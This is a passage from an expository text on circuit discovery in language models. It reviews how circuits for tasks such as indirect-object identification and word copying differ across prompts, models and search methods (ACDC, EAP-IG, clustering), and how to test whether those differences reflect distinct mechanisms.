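Suppose a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.80 and the threshold is 0.20. Removing the largest contribution lowers the weight to 0.45, and removing the next lowers it to 0.15, which is below the threshold, so only those two contributions go into the circuit. The removals are calculated from saved activations, so one run of the model is enough.

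On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, ACC++ circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges. The circuits depend on the threshold. ACC++ also can't trace what led an MLP block to send a signal, so two prompts could have similar circuits even if the MLP blocks processed them differently.

### Groups that depend on the model

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced the prompts that each model answered correctly. To compare two circuits, they listed each circuit's edges, each with its channel, and calculated how much the two lists overlapped. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two most similar groups of circuits.

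GPT-2 small's circuits split by name order and Pythia-160M's by wording. Gemma-2 2B's tended only somewhat to separate by name order, and several groups mixed prompts with different name orders and wordings. Because the same prompts formed different groups in different models, a researcher can't reliably choose the groups from the text alone.

The groups also depend on what counts as part of a circuit. The groups were least distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only nodes, more distinct when they compared edges, and most distinct when they included the channels. Two prompts may therefore seem to use the same circuit when compared by their heads, but different circuits when compared by their signals.

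To summarise a group, they chose the circuit $\hat{c}$ with the smallest total distance to the other circuits in the group $C$:

$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\min}\sum_{i} d(c_i, c)$$

The distance $d$ is 1 minus the overlap. The representative is the circuit of an actual prompt, so it can't combine edges that never occur together. In the two-route model, it would be {A, C} or {B, C}, never {A, B, C}. But the representative may include edges that matter only for the prompt it came from.

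Comparing the representative GPT-2 circuits for the two name orders showed that counting shared heads can both overstate and understate how similar two circuits are. Both circuits contain the name mover head that relies on different cues in the two name orders, but the signals reaching it at the final "to" point in roughly opposing directions (their cosine similarity is negative). Elsewhere, a head in one circuit receives nearly the same signals as a different head in the other. The comparison covers only one representative circuit from each group, so it can't show how common either pattern is.

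Franco and colleagues found a related pattern across languages when they translated indirect-object prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in every language, but often with different signals. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. For a general circuit covering all four languages, it would be easier to list the components than to describe the signals they send to one another.

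### Grouping prompts before the search

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* turns grouping into a step of the search for capability circuits. Its method, DCD-Cluster, doesn't need labels for the variants:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of high-scoring edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's list of marks to 20 numbers.
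4. Sort the prompts into groups with similar numbers, using the standard algorithm k-means.
5. Find a capability circuit for each group in the usual way.

The method worked well on mixtures of different tasks. For GPT-2 small, it divided a dataset of indirect-object prompts and repeated sequences into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits for the sequence groups were highly faithful on sequences but scored close to zero on almost all indirect-object prompts. The indirect-object circuits showed the reverse pattern. Random groups of the same prompts mixed both tasks, and each group's circuit worked on both.

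Within a single task, the results were weaker. The researchers first looked at the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. DCD-Cluster mostly kept these variants apart. All the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% for random groups.

The circuits from these groups didn't separate as clearly. Different circuits were faithful on different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two of the seven under random grouping. In the remaining 129 pairs, where at least one circuit transferred, DCD-Cluster showed no consistent advantage over random grouping.

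Part of this result is expected. If both circuits work on both variants, even a perfect division of the prompts gives circuits that work on both, as random groups do. The one-way pairs are more of a problem for the method, because in those pairs at least one circuit fails on the other variant. In one successful case, Llama 3.1 8B's circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, while the circuit for sums of two worked only on sums of two. The method didn't find such differences reliably.

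In the tests within one task, the researchers set DCD-Cluster's number of groups to the number of variants they had written, because the automatic choice divided the data too finely. Someone with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know that number. The method also inherits EAP-IG's errors, which are larger on single prompts. Noise in the scores could therefore put two prompts in different groups even if the model handled them the same way, so the researchers treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by running the circuits.

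They leave open how to assign a new prompt to one of the groups. One option is to score the edges on the new prompt and choose the group with the most similar scores. Testing each group's circuit on the prompt may be simpler, since it takes only one run per circuit.

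## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Different circuits for two prompts imply different mechanisms only if each mechanism leads to one circuit. If the search could have returned several circuits for the same prompt, the difference may come from the search. Researchers also lack a shared formal way to say when two findings are evidence for the same mechanism, as Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) observe in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*.

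### Two redundant edges

The hypothetical model in the previous section used edge A on prompt 1 and edge B on prompt 2, and both routes ended in edge C. Suppose instead that A and B carry the same signal on every prompt, and the node they feed sends the signal on through C if at least one of them delivers it. The logit difference is 4 if the signal gets through and 0 if it doesn't.

Patching either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other edge still delivers the signal. Both edges therefore have an indirect effect of 0, while C has an effect of −4. A search that ranks edges by these effects keeps C but drops the two edges that feed it, so the circuit fails.

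ACDC, which removes edges one at a time as long as the output hardly changes, does find a working circuit. If it tries A first, it removes A, then can't remove B, and returns {B, C}. If it tries B first, it returns {A, C}. Each circuit reproduces the logit difference of 4 exactly, as does {A, B, C}. A slight difference between two prompts could change which circuit ACDC returns, so it can return the same pair of circuits for the redundant model as for the model with separate routes.

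| | Separate routes | Redundant edges |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for prompts 1 and 2 | {A, C} and {B, C} | Possibly {A, C} and {B, C} |
| Overlap | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Running {A, C} on prompt 2 | Fails | Works |
| Corrupting A alone on prompt 1 | Destroys the answer | Changes nothing |

The overlap is the same in both models, but running each circuit on the other prompt tells them apart.

Gradient methods differ in how they treat redundancy. Suppose A and B each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the node adds them but never outputs more than 1. At the clean values the sum is 2, so a small change has no effect and EAP scores both edges at zero. EAP-IG weakens both signals together. With five blends, the sums are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the gradient is nonzero only at 0.4 and 0.8. Each edge therefore scores −4 × 2/5 = −1.6, and a large enough budget would include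 both.

Another remedy is to search in both directions. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) run one search that corrupts edges in a clean run and another that restores edges in a corrupted run. In the example, restoring either A or B alone brings the answer back. The researchers therefore classify an edge as redundant if only the restoring search finds it. On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, removing one such edge had little effect on the output. The classification works only if both searches return about the same number of edges, since a much larger circuit from one search will contain edges that are missing from the other only because the other is smaller.

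### Copying common and rare words

Makou and colleagues looked for misleading differences in trained models by changing the words in a task but not the rule. Each prompt is a list of random words: five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted the words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixes the bands. They ran ACDC on three separately generated datasets per condition for each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 capability circuits.

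The edges suggested that the models treat rare words differently. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges. In all five, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but only slightly. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. A researcher who compared only one rare-word circuit with one common-word circuit would see that they share just over a third of their edges, but would not know that two rare-word circuits share hardly more.

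When Makou and colleagues ran the circuits on other bands, most of the apparent specialisation disappeared. Pythia-1.4B's circuits averaged 0.88 accuracy on their own band and 0.86 on the others. But circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, while circuits for more common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. They attribute this to the extra edges in the rare-word circuits. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the direction of the difference reversed in four of the five models.

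They then kept only the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this shared core retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges that appeared in all five conditions weren't enough, and in Pythia-1.4B they retained only 14% of the performance. Redundancy would explain the difference, because if several edges are interchangeable and each circuit contains only some of them, few will appear in every circuit.

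The paper also reports that edges specific to one band help other bands 81–97% as much as their own. The gains on the edges' own band equal the entire gap between the five-condition core and the full circuit (0.76 in Pythia-1.4B), so the test probably added back every edge outside that core. If so, the result mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

As a further check, Makou and colleagues took the activations at the last position of a prompt in one band, inserted them into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model output the first prompt's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most half a percentage point. These models therefore represent the answer in the same form for every band. The swaps worked best late in the network, at layer 21 of 24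 in Pythia-1.4B, so earlier layers may still find the answer in different ways for different bands.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained on the circuit's own band. It disappeared under zero ablation, which Makou and colleagues take as a sign that the usual patching had produced it. But zero ablation also brought the larger models' accuracy close to zero, so there was little left to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage was about 7 points in two models but wasn't statistically significant. Overall, there is good evidence that any specialisation is small, but weaker evidence that there is none.

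### Whether the tests could have found a difference

Circuits would also appear to transfer under a test that never detects separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue that selects between them. With one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt. With the other, it has to ignore all but one word of the prompt and recall that word's partner from a memorised table.

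Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers damaged recall but not copying. So before searching for circuits, Makou and colleagues knew that these six models used different components for the two rules.

Their procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and an accuracy of 0.999 on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and an accuracy of 0.577 on each other's prompts, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing randomly between the two rules' answers. This makes the broad transfer between word frequencies more convincing. However, the researchers selected models with cleanly separated routes, and a large pretrained model might mix two mechanisms in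 a way these tests would miss.

The copying study is also limited to one family of models. Its circuits come from datasets of 1,050 prompts, so circuits from single prompts would probably vary more. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions, or send different features through it, and their circuits would still transfer.

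Makou and colleagues found one real effect of word frequency. When they read off the model's provisional answer after each layer, the answer settled later for rare words than for common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the delay was about 29% of the model's depth. Whether this counts as a different mechanism depends on what someone wants to explain. Judging by the circuits, the model seems to copy rare and common words in the same way, but a researcher studying when the answer forms would still have a difference to explain.

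### Scoring edges or scoring nodes

Many circuit studies use a lenient test that keeps every edge leaving a node if the search selected any of them. For example, if a circuit contains one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the test keeps all 100. Two circuits that contain different edges from the same nodes therefore get identical scores, even if only one of them works with just its own edges.

Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters, using the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges alone had an accuracy of 0.12. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same nodes raised the accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. A researcher who used only the lenient test would conclude that this shared core was nearly sufficient, even though most of the accuracy came from edges that the search had excluded.

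### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

The circuits in the copying study differed without anyone trying to make them differ. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits deliberately. They used a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. It rewards a circuit for giving the right answers with few edges while the rest of the model fails. After finding a circuit $R$, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

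$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

$E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more likely the search is to keep edge $e$. They ablated the other edges with zeros and called the resulting circuits "sheaves", meaning circuits that can work without any patched activations.

Two circuits found for indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, yet they had only 96 edges in common, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The overlap in nodes was 64%, so the circuits mostly connect the same components in different ways. On eight other test sets, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% overlapped by 5–11%.

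One objection is that the optimisation may build routes that the intact model doesn't use. The search considers a vast number of combinations and keeps one that gives the right answers when everything else is set to zero. The intact model never runs in that state, so a combination that works there may play no comparable role in a normal run.

Chen, Jin and colleagues reply that these circuits are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. They point out that removing either circuit lowers the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. They also found that methods that don't learn which edges to choose return varying circuits. ACDC's circuits changed when they altered only the order in which it examined heads within a layer, and EAP's changed when they altered only the names in the prompts.

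The removal result doesn't show that the intact model uses both circuits. Removing the smaller one leaves 93% of the larger one's edges in place, but the model still fails. If the circuits worked independently and removal did no other harm, the larger one should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or setting more than a thousand edges to zero does general damage.

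The results from other methods are better evidence that a task doesn't determine a unique circuit, though they don't support an overlap as low as 4%. With patched ablation, ACDC's circuits for different head orders shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they trained it only to choose the right name, and by 34% when they trained it to match the model's probabilities for all tokens. A circuit has fewer ways to match the whole output than to pick the right name. Someone explaining a model's answer usually wants the closer match, so the 34% is more relevant to them.

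### A circuit with three edges

Overlap also counts every edge equally. When Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated their search 20 times, the circuits had only 11 edges in common, but three of these were enough to choose the right name on 86.7% of prompts. These three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Deleting them reduced the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. Circuits with almost no overlap may therefore depend on the same few edges.

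This part may be a shortcut. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, the head is one of two negative name mover heads, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. In the three-edge circuit, the head gets no input that could direct its attention. It may therefore lower the logits of all the names in the sentence, and "John" would lose more than "Mary" because it occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by using the head differently from its normal role, as expected if the objection about optimisation is right.

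Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these three edges are unnecessary. After splitting the prompts by name order, they found accurate circuits that lacked these edges. But when the name order is fixed, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by choosing that position without identifying which name is repeated.

They also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to less than 32%. Like the redundant edges in the invented example, these edges look unimportant when patched one at a time but matter a great deal in combination. Simple redundancy can't fully explain this, because the three edges form a single chain. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the damage from removing a second must involve other paths through the model.

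### Why one prompt rules out few circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits should be common. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, then some circuits must give nearly the same output.

Many different circuits can produce the same score on a single prompt. For example, a model with 20 edges has 184,756 possible circuits of 10 edges. Suppose the output score lies between −10 and 10, and researchers round it to one decimal place. One prompt then has 201 possible scores, so on average about 919 circuits share each score. Two prompts have 201² = 40,401 combinations of scores, or about 4.6 circuits for each. Three prompts have over 8 million combinations, far more than there are circuits. Each added prompt can rule out circuits that matched on the earlier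 prompts by coincidence.

The argument shows that circuits can match one another, but the paper only assumes that they also match the full model. The average in the example also doesn't predict any particular circuit's score, since many circuits may score near zero and few near the model's value. More prompts help only if they test something new, so ten rewordings on which every circuit behaves the same would not rule anything out.

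Even complete data may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, known as identifiability, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small networks on logical functions, listed every valid explanation, and found several error-free circuits, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that fitted each network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Because everything can be checked in networks that small, the result can't be due to a shortage of data or a poor search.

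The noise that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured in EAP's scores can also make two prompts yield different circuits, even if every edge has the same true effect on both. EAP-IG can also choose edges that reproduce the behaviour poorly. In the copying task, its circuits had an accuracy of only 2–15% in the four larger models when they were the same size as ACDC's. If neither of two circuits reproduces the behaviour, comparing their edges gives little information about the mechanism.

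### When the difference is real

A model may still use more than one mechanism for a task. In some task variants, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, which is evidence of different mechanisms. So are the different signals that Franco and colleagues traced for the two name orders. The copying study is consistent with these findings, because changing the frequency of the words doesn't change the copying rule, while changing the name order changes which cues point to the right name.

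But Makou and colleagues note that the study of name orders didn't test whether a circuit from one group works on the other. Without that test, some differences in edges could be like the choice between A and B in the redundant model. The differences in signals are harder to explain that way, because they appear even when both circuits contain the same head.

Transfer tests can also mislead. A large circuit may contain the parts for two mechanisms, and a small one may fail only because it is missing one edge. The best evidence for separate mechanisms is that each circuit works on its own prompts but fails on the other's, and still fails on them when researchers repeat the search or moderately enlarge the circuits.

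Researchers can use interchange tests to check whether parts of different circuits do the same job. If the model uses the same mechanism for two prompts, they should be able to take the signal at one step from one prompt, insert it at the matching step for the other, and predict the new answer. Testing several steps is better than testing one near the output, where different computations may already have produced the same result. For the related problem of comparing two models, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the similarity of the models' internal representations to estimate whether their interpretations are equivalent, without relying on matching lists of edges.

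### Tests for a single prompt

Some tests of a circuit can't be run on a single answer. The independence test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, for example, requires a sample of prompts. A circuit for one answer can still be compared with random circuits of the same size, but this shows only that the selected edges do better than arbitrary ones.

Researchers can repeat the search on the same prompt. For the sarcoidosis question, they could reword the generic question in the corrupted prompt, add slight noise to the edge scores, or use another search method. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three repetitions, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges found in most of them, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. The kept edges still need a new faithfulness test as a set, because when several edges are interchangeable,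 each run may find a different one, and none of them would appear in most runs. Runs can also agree because they share a bias.

If the repetitions produce two faithful circuits, researchers can test whether the model depends on both. They would corrupt the edges found only in circuit 1, then those found only in circuit 2, and then both sets.

| Corrupting circuit 1's own edges | Corrupting circuit 2's own edges | Corrupting both | Likely reading |
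|---|---|---|---|
| Answer survives | Answer survives | Answer lost | Either route is enough |
| Answer lost | Answer survives | Answer lost | The model depends on circuit 1, and circuit 2 may work only in isolation |
| Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer lost | The model needs parts of both, or the corruption does general damage |
| Answer survives | Answer survives | Answer survives | The model has another route, or the edges common to both circuits are enough |

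Corrupting random sets of the same sizes would help identify general damage. Makou and colleagues say only this kind of targeted ablation could show that a model has several independent pathways, and their results don't settle the question.

Researchers can also test a circuit on paraphrases that were not used to find it, although a failure may only mean that the model handled the new wording differently. An ordinary paraphrase keeps the correct answer at the same letter, so a circuit that simply favoured option A would pass on every rewording of the sarcoidosis question. Researchers should therefore also reorder the options. If avascular necrosis becomes option C and the model chooses C, a circuit that links the diagnosis to its label should also choose C. If the circuit still chooses A, it reproduced the original output without that link.

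The most demanding test is to predict the effect of an intervention before carrying it out. Suppose a researcher claims that certain edges carry the name of the disease to the later parts of the model. Patching only those edges with values from a prompt that names another disease instead of "sarcoidosis" should then lower the probability of option A by about as much as changing the word in the prompt does. Patching the same edges with values from a prompt with a different patient age should have little effect. If both predictions hold, the edges carry information about the disease that affects this answer. If changing the word lowers the probability by 0.40 but patching the edges lowers it by only 0.05, the edges carry little of that effect by themselves, however faithful the circuit is. Even if the two drops match, a redundant route may carry the same information. The researcher can look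 for one by changing the word in the prompt while holding the chosen edges at their original values.
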